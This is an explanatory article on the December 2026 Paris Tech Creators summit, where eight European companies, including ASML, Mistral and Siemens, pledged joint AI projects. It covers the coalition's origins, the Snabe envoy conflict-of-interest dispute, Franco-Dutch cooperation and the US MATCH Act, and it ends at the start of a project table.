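# The Paris Tech Creators Summit of December 2026 and the AI Pledge by Eight European Companies

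## What happened at the Tech Creators summit in Paris?

The Tech Creators summit was a meeting of European political leaders and large technology companies at the Élysée Palace in Paris, the French president's official residence, on Wednesday 2 December 2026. French President Emmanuel Macron and Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten co-chaired it. The summit centred on eight companies: Airbus (aircraft), ASML (machines for making computer chips), BMW (cars), Ericsson and Nokia (telecommunications equipment), Mistral AI (AI models), SAP (business software) and Siemens (industrial engineering). They pledged to work together on projects that would speed up the development of AI in Europe.

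The eight companies make up the Tech Creators Coalition (TCC), a standing group of European technology companies. The meeting was the coalition's first summit, according to Dagblad010's *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML* (2026), a report from the Dutch news agency ANP. The two chairs were joined by Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission (the EU's executive), Finnish president Alexander Stubb and Croatian prime minister Andrej Plenković.

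The leaders met because they were worried about falling behind the United States and China. Two days earlier, Jim Hagemann Snabe, the EU's special envoy for AI, had warned that Europe had 12 to 18 months to speed up if it wanted to close the gap. Snabe also chairs the board of Siemens, one of the eight companies. Glas Slavonije's *EU čelnici raspravljali o AI-ju* (2026), the fullest press account of the day, reports both the warning and the leaders' remarks.

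### The order of the day

The day began with a Franco-Dutch government seminar, where ministers discussed closer cooperation. The summit followed, according to the French presidency's *Sommet des Tech Creators* (2026). Macron and Jetten had also met the press by 16:15, when ANP published its report. Jetten told reporters that the MATCH Act was "extraordinarily unwise". The bill, which is in the US Congress, would extend American limits on chip-equipment exports to allied companies such as ASML.

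The politicians met with the companies at the working session. Press photographs show Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, alongside Christophe Fouquet of ASML and Roland Busch of Siemens. Mensch told the meeting that Europe must not stay out of AI and that it mainly needed capital to catch up. Plenković came at Macron's invitation and brought the heads of three companies based in Croatia, Infobip, Ericsson Nikola Tesla and Končar. He said he came to signal that small countries could contribute too. His examples included autonomous mine clearance and drones without Chinese components.

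In the closing statements, Macron said that everyone in the session had felt Europe must move faster, and that it could still win the race. Jetten said that the companies had presented concrete projects. Von der Leyen spoke of AI moving from the screen into the physical world, where Europe's industrial data and engineering expertise would be an advantage. Stubb called AI the most significant technology in human history and thought that Europe could lead in it, partly because of its stronger ethical standards, though nobody seems to have explained how those standards would make up for a shortage of capital or chips.

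The Élysée posted the main documents that evening, at 19:30 and 19:35. A summit dinner stood in the presidential diary for 20:00.

### What came out of it

Four separate things emerged from the day:

- The eight companies announced joint projects, which range from European computing capacity and chip design centres to AI for designing aircraft and cars.
- The Élysée published the Paris call, a text on industrial policy that ends in "a joint call for action"; its full title is the Élysée's *Paris call for European technological and industrial leadership and competitiveness* (2026).
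- Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland, with the European Commission, launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit public-private research lab.
- Some 80 companies presented about 30 further projects, which together come to more than €3 billion.

Press reports tend not to separate these. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*, for example, covers the eight companies, the 80 and the seven countries within a few lines. It also mentions the Sovereign Tech Equity Fund (STEF), an EU instrument for buying shares in strategic technology companies. The Commission is still preparing that fund, so it was not a product of the summit.

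The most harmful confusion is over the money, because the figures measure different things. The largest, €150 billion, is the French presidency's upper estimate of what the eight companies' projects could add to Europe's annual GDP by 2030–2035. Nobody promised to spend that sum. Euronews' *Eight European groups join forces at Paris Tech Creators Summit* (2026) shortened the estimate to projects that "could generate up to 150 billion euros a year", which a reader could easily take for revenue. The €3 billion is the combined size of the projects from the other 80 companies. EFAI has a separate budget, initially a little over €1 billion.

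The Paris call of 2 December, which is about industry and competitiveness, is separate from the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Élysée's call dates from 9 November, more than three weeks before the summit, and deals with making advanced AI safe.

### The date

The pledge was almost certainly announced on Wednesday 2 December. The Élysée dates the summit to that day, Euronews' *French President Macron and Dutch PM Jetten host Tech Creators Summit* (2026) previewed it around midday, and ANP reported on it that afternoon. A wire report republished by Hürriyet Daily News says Macron and Jetten announced the initiative "on Dec. 3", but the caption of the photograph above the article places the working session on Wednesday 2 December.

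Hürriyet published its article on 3 December, and an editor may have put in the publication date. The confusion could also have come partly from a second event, Adopt AI, a congress on the use of AI in business that was meeting at the Grand Palais, a short walk from the Élysée. Some reporters covered the two events together. *Europa reivindica su papel en la inteligencia artificial* (González, 2026) did so for the Spanish broadcaster RTVE.

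### The layers of an AI system

Knowing what an AI system depends on makes the leaders' and companies' arguments easier to follow. People in the industry call this the "stack", a series of layers that each need the ones beneath them.

The equipment for making chips is at the bottom. The most demanding step is lithography, in which a machine uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Finer patterns allow more computing elements to fit on a chip. ASML builds these machines and, as The Innovator notes, dominates the field. Macron said at the summit that the most advanced chips cannot exist without ASML. That claim is fair, and ASML's position gives Europe its strongest leverage.

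Macron said Europe must also start designing its own chips, which means deciding what circuits a chip will contain and how they connect. Design and manufacture are usually separate businesses. NVIDIA, the American company whose processors dominate AI, designs its chips and pays other firms, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, to make them. This is how Europe can host the world's leading maker of lithography machines and still largely buy its AI chips from abroad.

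The finished chips go into data centres, buildings that hold thousands of them along with cooling and network equipment. Data centres use a lot of electricity, so engineers give their size in megawatts. Mistral is building a 44-megawatt data centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris. Glas Slavonije cites International Energy Agency figures that put Europe's electricity prices at twice those of the United States and 50% above China's. The EU nevertheless wants to triple its data-centre capacity within seven years.

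Models run on this hardware. A model is a program that gets its behaviour from training, in which a computer adjusts billions of numerical settings until the program does well on a vast body of examples. The top layer is applications, which are products that use a model, such as a chatbot or a tool that simulates a car crash before anyone has built the car. Industrial AI is AI for designing, making and running physical products. Most of the eight companies work in this field, and it is the basis for Snabe's optimism. He argues that the race is also about what the technology is used for, and that Europe has the engineering knowledge, industrial data and physical setting that AI for the physical world needs.

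If any layer fails, everything above it stops. A carmaker with good crash data can do little with it if no model is available, and a model developer can do nothing without chips. Mensch has therefore called for a European value chain "from electricity to applications". His position is coherent, but it also serves his interests, because the company he heads would receive much of the investment.

### Compute, frontier models and technological sovereignty

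Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that carry out many simple calculations at once. Training a large model takes a lot of compute, sometimes over months. Running it takes a little for every request, which adds up when millions of people use it. A developer without enough compute must train smaller models or train more slowly, however good its researchers are.

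Computing capacity is usually measured in GPU-hours (one GPU running for one hour). The seven countries behind EFAI plan to give their joint lab access to 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years, according to the Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). That equals about 11,400 GPUs running continuously, since a year has 8,760 hours. The French company Mistral already has 18,000 of NVIDIA's GB200 systems in its first installation, according to NVIDIA, which is more hardware than the seven governments are offering.

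A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. The term has no fixed threshold, and a model can lose the label when a competitor releases something better. To stay at the frontier, a company has to keep paying to train new models, with more compute each time.

European leaders disagree on whether Europe needs to develop frontier AI itself. In her September 2026 State of the Union address, von der Leyen said that Europeans "do not need to be the ones who develop the frontier technology" to gain the most from it. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) called this a major shift from the year before, when the Commission said European AI was essential to the continent's independence. Macron's talk of winning the race is in tension with her position. The pledge leaves room for both views, since most of the projects concern industrial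 AI, while the computing capacity from Mistral and ASML is meant to power "cutting-edge AI models".

The objection to relying on foreign frontier models is that foreign governments can withdraw them. Technological sovereignty is the ability to obtain, run and develop key technologies without another state being able to cut off access. Losing access was a fairly abstract concern in Europe for most of the past decade, but it became concrete in June 2026, when the US government tightened access to the top models of Anthropic, an American AI company. The G7 summit in Evian and the VivaTech fair in Paris opened within days, and *Europe frets over American AI as the tech world descends on France* (Stanciuc, 2026) described sovereignty as the obsession of both. The models became available again on 1 July, according to an October 2026 Lawfare analysis, but European companies had seen that the US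 government could withdraw them.

Politicians use the word in at least two ways, which lead to different policies. Von der Leyen used the narrower sense in Paris. She said the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year, so Europe should invest "where the risks of dependency are the greatest". On that view, a foreign supplier is a problem only if losing it would hurt and no substitute exists. A joint statement that the Government of the Netherlands (2026) published in September, after talks with France, is similar in its emphasis on resilience against future shocks.

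Macron often means something broader. He has called for the EU to prefer European suppliers in public purchasing and to apply sovereignty criteria when choosing sites for AI gigafactories, its planned very large AI data centres. He has also asked big companies to buy European where a competitive product is already on sale, Science|Business reported. This is industrial policy as much as security policy, because it would steer orders to European firms even where nobody threatens to cut off the alternative. Buyers would bear the loss if the European product were more expensive or worse.

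Neither sense amounts to self-sufficiency, and the summit's own projects are not self-sufficient. Mistral trains its models on NVIDIA's processors, and AMD, another American chip designer, is one of EFAI's founding private partners. Even ASML, in the layer where Europe is strongest, is exposed to decisions in Washington, as Jetten's complaint about the MATCH Act showed a few hours before the dinner.

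## Who are the eight companies, and how did they come to act together?

Mistral is the only one of the eight companies whose main business is building general AI models. The others either supply the people who build AI or use it to design products and run factories. Mistral is also the only one founded this millennium. Siemens dates from 1847 and Nokia from 1865, as The Stack noted when the first seven companies made a joint appeal in May 2026.

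### What each company makes and brings to AI

ASML, based in Veldhoven in the Netherlands, is at the bottom of the AI stack, supplying lithography machines to the chip industry. It is also a customer for AI, because it has money to invest and very complicated machines to design.

Ericsson of Sweden and Nokia of Finland make equipment for phone and data networks, and they compete directly. Networks aren't usually included in the stack. A chatbot needs only an ordinary internet connection, but robots, vehicles and factory machines that rely on a distant data centre need fast and dependable links. The two companies therefore have a lot to gain if AI moves into physical equipment.

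Mistral, based in Paris, makes the models. It launched in 2023 and specialises in open-weight models, which customers can download and run on their own computers. Its selling point is control, since customers can keep their data in-house and don't depend on one supplier's prices or willingness to keep serving them. According to its September 2026 funding announcement, *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, Mistral operates in 20 countries and serves more than 125 large businesses. It also calls itself the only AI company building the "full stack" of open-weight models, computing capacity and finished products. That is a stretch, because Google offers all three and also designs its own chips.

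Siemens, based in Munich, sells factory automation equipment and software for designing and simulating products. *Can Europe's industrial legacy give it an AI advantage?* (Forsdick, 2026), a profile in Fortune, describes the company as "betting big on industrial AI". This strategy depends on data from Europe's manufacturers. Much of that data belongs to Siemens's customers, so the company will need their cooperation to train models on it.

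SAP, also German, works in the application layer, making software that businesses use to keep accounts, order parts and pay staff. It can offer a route into thousands of companies whose daily records already pass through its programs.

Airbus and BMW are at the top of the stack, as users. Airbus builds airliners, helicopters and satellites, which take years to design and test, so better simulation could save a great deal of time. BMW has the same interest in simulation for its cars. BMW Group (2026) reported in May that it runs thousands of virtual crashes every week and has built up more than a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of results. General AI models have not been trained on most of this data. BMW wants to use it to train what it calls Large Industry Models, which learn from engineering and simulation data how a car body behaves in a collision.

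Together, the seven companies other than BMW report €417 billion in revenue, a market value of almost €1.1 trillion and over 957,000 jobs. They also spend more than €40 billion a year on research and development and control 213,000 patents. These figures come from the appeal of May 2026, which Ericsson released as *Europe's Tech Creators' Wake-Up Call*. BMW did not sign it, so the totals exclude BMW, though the companies gave no breakdown. BMW had revenue of €133.5 billion in 2025 and 154,540 employees at the end of that year.

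Politicians listen to the group because of these numbers, but the numbers are a poor measure of its strength in AI. The research budget covers everything from aircraft to phone networks, and the jobs are spread around the world. Mistral, the only specialist in general models, accounts for very little of the total. Investors valued it at just over €21 billion in September, about 2% of the combined value the seven reported in May.

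### The ties between them before the summit

ASML already owned part of Mistral. It invested €1.3 billion in September 2025 and received about 11% of the company "on a fully diluted basis", ASML (2025) announced. That percentage counts existing stock plus any that Mistral would have to issue if everyone with options or similar rights used them. ASML became Mistral's largest shareholder and supplied most of a €1.7 billion funding round, according to Capital Brief's *ASML becomes biggest Mistral shareholder with EU1.3b investment*. The round valued Mistral at €11.7 billion, Bits&Chips' *ASML places €1.3B AI bet on Mistral* reported.

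ASML also gained a seat on Mistral's Strategic Committee for its chief financial officer, Roger Dassen. Capital Brief called this a board seat, but ASML's release says the role is advisory. At the same time, the two companies agreed to explore using Mistral's models in ASML's products, research and operations. Because ASML is an investor in Mistral, its shareholders benefit from any public support that raises Mistral's value, including support for projects the two companies present to governments together.

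Mistral raised another €3 billion in September 2026. ASML took part, but Mistral did not disclose how much ASML paid or what share it now holds. If ASML had bought nothing, the new shares would have cut its 11% stake to roughly 9.5%, so its current stake is probably somewhat higher than that.

The same round gave the EU a financial interest in Mistral. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* that Samsung Electronics led it and that the European Commission's Scaleup Europe Fund was one of the co-leads. The investment firm EQT manages the fund, so Commission officials may have had little to do with the decision to invest. Even so, when Mensch asks von der Leyen for better conditions for European AI companies, he is asking the head of an institution whose fund has invested in his company.

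Mistral has commercial ties to other members. It names Airbus as a customer, and it agreed with BMW in May 2026 to work on AI for crash simulation. BMW supplies the engineering data and Mistral trains the models. Several projects from the summit follow the same pattern. At least one, on AI for vehicle design and safety simulation, looks like an extension of work BMW and Mistral had already begun.

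The three German companies have worked together for longer. BMW, SAP and Siemens helped found Catena-X, a network through which carmakers and their suppliers exchange data (BMW Group, *The alliance for secure and cross-company data exchange in the automotive industry*). In January 2023 they and seven other companies set up a joint venture to run services on that network (BMW Group, *With the foundation of the joint venture Cofinity-X*, 2023). According to BMW Group, the three were also founding members of QUTAC, a German consortium for the industrial use of quantum computers.

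### From an opinion piece to a standing group

Several of the chief executives had signed joint appeals before. Airbus, Siemens and Mistral belonged to an alliance of 60 companies that formed at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, according to Agence Europe's *60 major companies join forces to help European AI take off*. Guillaume Faury of Airbus and Christophe Fouquet of ASML signed an open letter on the EU's AI rules that AI Champions published. The heads of SAP and Nokia signed *A CEO call for Europe’s competitiveness and security*, an appeal from the trade association DIGITALEUROPE. These efforts had many signatories. The group that emerged in 2026 was much smaller and wanted regular meetings.

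It first appeared in late April 2026, when the chief executives of Airbus, ASML, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens met von der Leyen in Brussels. The Stack reported that all seven attended, but a photo caption in IO+'s *Europe’s tech leaders issue warning* (2026) lists every company except Mistral.

On 5 May the seven published an opinion piece in newspapers in eight countries, including Les Echos in France, Handelsblatt in Germany and Het Financieele Dagblad in the Netherlands. ASML (2026) released the full text. The executives wrote that Europe was losing competitiveness every day in a crisis "largely of our own making". They blamed fragmented markets and overlapping rules, and asked for simpler digital regulation and easier mergers. They called themselves "European tech creators", which gave the later group its name.

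Near the end of the text, the executives asked for "a dedicated forum where business and political leaders can continuously align", so that companies could influence policies while officials were still working on them. This request mattered more to later events than its placement suggests. Most of the other demands needed new laws, but von der Leyen could grant this one herself.

Some people in the industry disagreed with the diagnosis. The Stack quoted David Soldani, a senior vice president at the telecom company Rakuten Mobile, who thought Europe's real weakness was in computing platforms. Daniel Keiper-Knorr, a partner at the venture capital firm Speedinvest, argued that no amount of public money could do as much as a single European capital market. Neither thought lighter rules would be enough. The chief executives had also asked for more than lighter rules, but their complaints about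 regulation got most of the attention.

By June the seven had formed a standing group, the European Tech Creators, which had a permanent dialogue with von der Leyen, according to The Next Web's *Europe's biggest tech CEOs have formed a standing lobby group*. Fouquet, Faury, Mensch and Börje Ekholm, the outgoing head of Ericsson, met her again that month. Fouquet told reporters in Brussels that it made little sense to write very complex policies and then promise to simplify them. Mensch said that in two years it might already be too late for Europe to catch up in AI.

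The full name, European Tech Creators Coalition, was in official use by 2 September, when the French and Dutch governments included it in a joint statement, Government of the Netherlands' *Franco-Dutch tech dialogue* (2026). The statement gave industry the lead in finding strategic projects and investment opportunities, while governments and the Commission would remove obstacles. The group had mainly made requests until then, but was now supposed to bring "bankable projects" of its own, which the eight companies set out to do in Paris three months later.

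BMW was not among the seven companies The Next Web listed in June, so it joined between then and the summit. Neither BMW nor the coalition seems to have announced when or why. It most likely joined because the coalition was moving from appeals to projects. The original seven included no carmaker, and cars are one of the main products to which Europe could apply industrial AI. BMW already had an agreement with Mistral and had worked with SAP and Siemens for years, so it was an easy company to add.

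### The dispute over access to the Commission

From the start, centre-left members of the European Parliament and lobbying watchdogs criticised the group's closeness to von der Leyen, arguing that the Commission was too close to companies it regulates. Faury did not dispute the lobbying label. The Next Web quoted him as saying, "If it is a lobbying exercise, it's a lobbying exercise for successful Europe".

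The critics' best circumstantial evidence is the timing of the Digital Omnibus on AI, the amendments that delay and simplify parts of the EU's AI Act. Within a week of the April meeting, the EU institutions began moving towards a deal, and they reached a provisional one on 7 May. But talks on the amendments were already under way, and Germany had been pressing for lighter rules independently, so the timing doesn't show that the meeting caused the deal. The companies may have helped speed up a decision that was coming anyway.

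The sharper dispute is about Jim Hagemann Snabe, whom the Commission appointed special envoy for industrial AI on 3 June 2026 while he was chairman of Siemens's supervisory board, a post he has held since 2018. He is also a former chief executive of SAP, as The Next Web's *Von der Leyen’s AI envoy pick triggers conflict-of-interest backlash* pointed out, so he has led two of the eight companies. *Von der Leyen’s AI pick triggers conflict-of-interest criticism* (Haeck, 2026) reports that the appointment came only weeks after Siemens helped secure the rollback of the AI rules.

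Snabe advises von der Leyen and Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, and is to write a report with recommendations on industrial AI. The post is unpaid and runs until 31 March 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence*. Snabe agreed to suspend his roles at Google Cloud and C3.ai, an American AI company, but did not have to give up the chair of Siemens.

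Forty-one centre-left MEPs, led by Brando Benifei of Italy, asked the Commission to publish the AI envoy's declaration of interests and its own assessment of possible conflicts. They also asked what would stop one company from gaining privileged access (Bertuzzi, 2026, *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions*). On 10 June, four campaign groups asked the Commission to revoke the appointment, arguing that no safeguard could remove the conflict (The Good Lobby, 2026, *Revoke the appointment of the AI Envoy*).

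Besides Siemens, the four groups were also concerned about Snabe's seats on the boards of Bloom Energy, which supplies on-site power for data centres, and Temasek, an investment fund with holdings in Amazon, Nvidia and Alibaba. One of the groups, Corporate Europe Observatory, added that he owned millions of euros' worth of shares in AI companies.

The Commission replied that it had assessed his outside activities before the appointment and found no conflict of interest. It said it had chosen him for expertise that its own staff did not have to the same extent. It also promised "robust safeguards" (Agence Europe, *European Commission says it has put “robust safeguards” in place*, 2026). When journalists asked what these were, Commission spokesperson Balazs Ujvari declined to give details, citing data protection (Cuomo, *The EU does not view the activities of the newly appointed special envoy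 at Siemens as a problem*, 2026).

Fouquet defended Snabe in more personal terms. He said that von der Leyen had asked someone from industry to help, that Snabe had agreed, and that people had responded by "accusing that person of conflict of interest".

Fouquet has a point that an adviser who knows industrial AI well will almost always come from a company that sells it, but the Commission's answers are weak. Snabe's lack of a salary as an adviser does not address the worry that Siemens could profit from his advice. He suspended his roles at two American firms but kept his role at Siemens, the company with the most obvious stake in EU policy on industrial AI.

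The Commission also said that Snabe would work only on innovation and have no part in legislative or regulatory matters. But its description of the job is broader and includes contributing to "strategic policy considerations" so that innovation and the EU's legislative framework fit together. No critic has shown that he steered a decision towards Siemens, but outsiders cannot check without the details of the safeguards.

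The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry on 10 September. It seems to concern only the campaigners' June letter to the Commission, although Transparency International EU, another of the four groups, welcomed it as an inquiry into the appointment itself in *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026). The Commission had not answered the letter, and the Ombudsman asked it to do so, according to MLex's *Unanswered query over EU industrial AI envoy's impartiality draws in ombudsman* (2026). The Commission could reply and still leave Snabe in his post. In a 2015 case, the Ombudsman did rule on the substance and found that the Commission had failed to deal with concerns about another special adviser, the German politician Edmund Stoiber.

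## Why did France and the Netherlands host the summit together?

The summit grew out of talks between the French and Dutch governments. On 2 September 2026, Macron and Jetten visited ASML together and promised to extend their cooperation on technology to the rest of Europe, with the Tech Creators Coalition as a partner. The two countries also had a business link, since the Dutch company ASML was already the largest shareholder in the French company Mistral.

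### What each government brings and wants

France has Mistral and a large supply of nuclear power. Its reactors generate about two thirds of the country's electricity and run day and night, which suits data centres. Macron has used this supply to court data-centre investors since the Paris AI summit of February 2025.

Macron's campaign for European sovereignty goes back at least to a speech at the Sorbonne in 2017. Governments in the trade-minded north of Europe have often suspected that by sovereignty he meant protection for French industry. That suspicion is harder to hold when the Dutch prime minister co-hosts the event.

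The Netherlands is home to ASML, and its economy depends on trade. The Dutch government wants ASML to stay free to sell abroad. In 2026 the government needed allies to protect that freedom, because the US Congress was considering the MATCH Act, which could end most of ASML's business in China.

### From the innovation pact to the visit to ASML

The two governments first held joint consultations in Paris in March 2022. They talked mainly about Ukraine, the Sahel and defence, according to a Dutch press release, *France and Netherlands Government Defence Consultations* (2022).

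Technology became prominent in the second round. On 12 April 2023, during Macron's state visit to the Netherlands, the two governments signed a pact for innovation and sustainable growth. Both countries' employers' organisations, VNO-NCW and MEDEF, also signed it (Government of the Netherlands, 2023). The pact covers semiconductors, quantum technology, cybersecurity, AI and photonics (technology that uses light to carry or process data), according to Netherlands and You's *Franco-Dutch Pact for Innovation and Sustainable Growth*. It also covers green energy, farming and transport.

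The Dutch-French innovation pact is a loose arrangement. It aims to bring the two countries' investments and research programmes closer together, and companies and research institutes can apply to join through an online form, as VNO-NCW's *The Dutch-French Innovation Pact* explains. In September 2026 the two governments called their work under the pact fruitful, but they did not name a project that had come out of it. The pact's main use may have been to put officials and employers in touch.

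The third round of government consultations took place on 2 December 2026, more than three and a half years after the second, although VNO-NCW describes the consultations as annual. Relations picked up after Jetten's government took office around the beginning of March 2026. Within days his foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, visited Paris, where the two sides saw opportunities in advanced technology, energy and defence, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *Netherlands* (2026).

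The visit to ASML followed in September. The Dutch government's information service said the visit was about the importance both countries attached to the European tech industry (Nieuws.nl's *Macron en Jetten bezoeken ASML* (2026)). Jetten said in Eindhoven that the EU must become a tech giant itself (Nieuws.nl's *Jetten* (2026)). The two leaders also warned that prosperity and even military power increasingly depended on technology (The Hague Insider's *Jetten and Macron at ASML* (2026)).

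### The joint statement of 2 September

The joint statement, which the Dutch government published the same day, covers the AI stack from frontier models through compute to semiconductors, along with the minerals and materials that chips require. It also includes photonics and quantum technology as the basis for future computing.

The governments concluded from this that Europe "must remain indispensable in the AI and compute tech stack", which is a more modest aim than self-sufficiency. If other countries cannot do without some European products, they have a reason not to cut Europe off from theirs. ASML's machines are the obvious example, and the governments also claimed a strong position in embedded AI (AI built into devices and machines). But the word "remain" overstates Europe's position, because Europe has few other products in the stack that the rest of the world could not replace.

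The most contested part is French and Dutch support for "targeted and proportionate European content criteria" in public procurement and public aid for digital technology and infrastructure. Such criteria require or reward a minimum European share in what governments buy or subsidise. The two countries presented them as part of the EU's Tech Sovereignty Package, along with stronger protection for sensitive data in the cloud. They were particularly worried about extraterritorial laws, which a state applies to people or companies outside its borders.

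They also wanted "targeted European action" on developing and accessing frontier AI models. That went further than von der Leyen's State of the Union address the same month.

France and the Netherlands sought capital from EU funds that could make large equity investments, including a possible STEF. The intended practical results were investment commitments, closer links between European buyers and suppliers, and the "bankable projects" expected from industry, meaning projects that lenders or investors would finance because they expect to be repaid.

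The governments gave no sums or deadlines, so a reader in September had no way to judge whether they had failed. The summit three months later was the first real test of their promise, and it did at least produce a list of projects.

### What the government seminar produced

Before the summit opened on 2 December, French and Dutch ministers met at the Élysée for the third round of consultations. They discussed economic security, competitiveness and European sovereignty, with particular attention to defence, according to the Élysée's *Séminaire gouvernemental franco-néerlandais* (2026).

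France and the Netherlands issued a joint declaration with 11 chapters, including one each on digital policy and competitiveness, but also on the Middle East, organised crime and culture. In the opening, the governments call for investment in Europe's technological and industrial future "to make our Union a sovereign power" (Élysée's *Joint declaration* (2026)).

The most striking result was a framework for France and the Netherlands to cooperate on "forward" nuclear deterrence, Macron's March 2026 initiative to involve European partners more closely in French deterrence. The two countries will hold a structured dialogue and look for ways for their armed forces to work together, according to Xinhua's *France, Netherlands agree on bilateral cooperation framework for nuclear deterrence* (2026). Officials must have settled the text beforehand, because the French presidency posted it at 13:00,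 half an hour after the seminar's scheduled start (Élysée's *Déclaration conjointe sur le renforcement de la coopération* (2026)).

Under the framework, France keeps its nuclear deterrent independent, and the Netherlands continues to provide aircraft for NATO's nuclear mission, which relies on American weapons (Xinhua's *La France et les Pays-Bas annoncent le renforcement de leur coopération* (2026)). The Dutch did not get special treatment, since eight countries, including Germany and Britain, initially joined Macron's initiative, and France issued a similar statement with Denmark a day later. Still, a Dutch government willing to discuss nuclear deterrence with France was unlikely to object to a joint technology summit as too closely associated with France.

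### The MATCH Act

In April 2026, several members of Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. It would tighten limits on the export of chipmaking equipment to China by companies from the United States and allied countries.

This would bar ASML from selling or servicing chip machines in China and put up to $9 billion in sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Lithography machines need regular maintenance, so without servicing, Chinese factories could lose the use of machines they have already bought. The Netherlands has never allowed ASML to ship its most advanced type of machine to China, so the dispute is about the older models the company still sells there.

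An American law can affect a Dutch company in two ways. Washington can press the Dutch government to change its export rules, which is one of the bill's purposes. The United States also claims authority over some foreign-made goods that contain American parts or technology, and ASML builds light sources in San Diego for its machines. The bill could also affect Japanese manufacturers such as Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron.

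The sponsors, who come from both parties, want to keep advanced chip technology away from Chinese companies. Given that goal, the argument for including allies is fairly strong. If an American manufacturer must turn down a Chinese order that a Dutch or Japanese company is allowed to accept, the Chinese customer still gets its equipment and the American company loses the sale. A recent controversy over the possible smuggling of Nvidia chips into China has made Congress more receptive, though a lithography machine is much harder to smuggle than a chip.

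The Dutch government formally rejected the US MATCH Act in November, citing sovereignty and the economic risks (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). It called the bill's reach over ASML's sales to China unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that the bill damaged the national interests of the Netherlands and other European countries. Four days later, EU trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said that allies should agree on export controls together.

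In Paris, Jetten objected that the measure was unilateral and extraterritorial. He planned to raise it with President Donald Trump at the G20 summit in Miami later in December, according to Xinhua's *Le PM néerlandais critique le projet américain de nouvelles restrictions* (2026). He also argued that the United States and Europe needed each other and that agreements already dealt with the concerns about advanced technology. Dagblad010 pointed out that the bill would also hurt France because of its large chip industry.

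Jetten's case is stronger on who should decide than on what China should be able to buy. The existing agreements still allow ASML machine sales that the bill's sponsors want to stop, and he did not explain in Paris why those sales were safe. His government usually answers that Dutch export controls are among the strictest in Europe, but that will not persuade a senator who compares them with American controls.

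By the time of the summit, the Dutch had the backing of the Commission and several large EU countries, and Brussels was considering retaliation, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten calls US MATCH Act chip restrictions 'extremely unwise'* (2026). The Dutch had little time, because the MATCH Act's sponsors had attached it to the annual US defence legislation, which Congress aims to pass before the end of the year. Dagblad010 expected a vote in mid-December and saw almost no chance of stopping the bill while it remained attached.

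The outlook for the Dutch then improved. On 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, thought the bill was too broad and might be left out of the defence legislation. Sjoerdsma was due in Washington on 9 and 10 December to argue against the bill. A delay would give ASML more time, but the company would still be at risk, because China accounts for about a fifth of its revenue and Gallego still expected Congress to support further limits on advanced chip technology.

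### Has Dutch policy moved towards the French position?

The Dutch position has moved, at least on public purchasing and in its language. In their 2023 declaration, the two governments paired preserving an open economy with strategic autonomy, the ability to act without depending on other powers. In July of that year, the Netherlands joined Belgium, Finland, Portugal and Slovakia in a paper on "open strategic autonomy", listed among the Dutch government's position papers in Netherlands and You's *Documents*. France did not sign it. The word "open" mattered to the Dutch because they wanted Europe to become less dependent without closing its markets.

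A Dutch prime minister signed the September 2026 statement, which contains French ideas. It supports European content criteria, which give European suppliers an advantage over foreign ones, and calls for policies that create "predictable European demand". It does not mention an open economy.

The joint statement shows only what the Dutch could accept, which may be more than they would have asked for. The phrase "targeted and proportionate" also leaves them room to oppose a broad preference for European products when EU governments negotiate the rules. Their votes on those rules will be better evidence of their position than the statement.

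American policy probably contributed more to the change than French persuasion did. Table.Media's *New government coalition in The Hague* (2026) suggests that when Jetten's coalition presented its plans in February 2026, closer European cooperation mostly meant cooperation on defence. The MATCH Act came in April, the US government's restrictions on Anthropic's models also worried Europeans in June, and the statement with France followed in September. This sequence is consistent with an American cause but does not prove one.

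The Netherlands still approaches ASML as a trading nation. Like Macron, Jetten talks about sovereignty, but he wants it so that ASML can keep selling to China.

### Germany and the other governments

Germany had a lot at stake in Paris. BMW, SAP and Siemens are German, and the German state owns about a tenth of Airbus, roughly the same share as the French state. But the press did not report that the German chancellor attended the working session. Besides the two hosts, the leaders it named there came from Finland, Croatia and the European Commission.

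Germany joined the launch of EFAI, so it was not boycotting the event. It also works with France separately. The two countries hosted a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin in November 2025. In July 2026 they agreed on a roadmap for cooperation between SPRIND, Germany's agency for breakthrough innovation, and a similar agency that France plans to create, according to a declaration on the German chancellor's website (Bundeskanzler, 2026). The declaration also covers venture capital for microelectronics.

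With those channels already open, the German government may have seen little need to co-host. German companies attended anyway, and Roland Busch of Siemens could speak for the country's industry. But European content criteria would have little effect without German support, because Germany is the EU's largest economy. The German government made no known commitment on these criteria in Paris.

The other governments' involvement only loosely matched where the companies were based. Finland, the home of Nokia, sent its president and joined EFAI. Italy, Luxembourg and Poland also joined, though none of the eight companies is based there. Sweden, the home of Ericsson, did not join.

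## What did the eight companies commit to?

The eight companies committed to developing a set of joint projects. The French news agency AFP described four, based on information from the Élysée, but Christophe Fouquet of ASML announced that the companies had drawn up eight concrete projects and would develop them further over the coming months, according to *European AI initiative aims to narrow the technology gap* (Kitson, 2026).

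| Project | Companies | Date in press reports | Budget in press reports |
|---|---|---|---|
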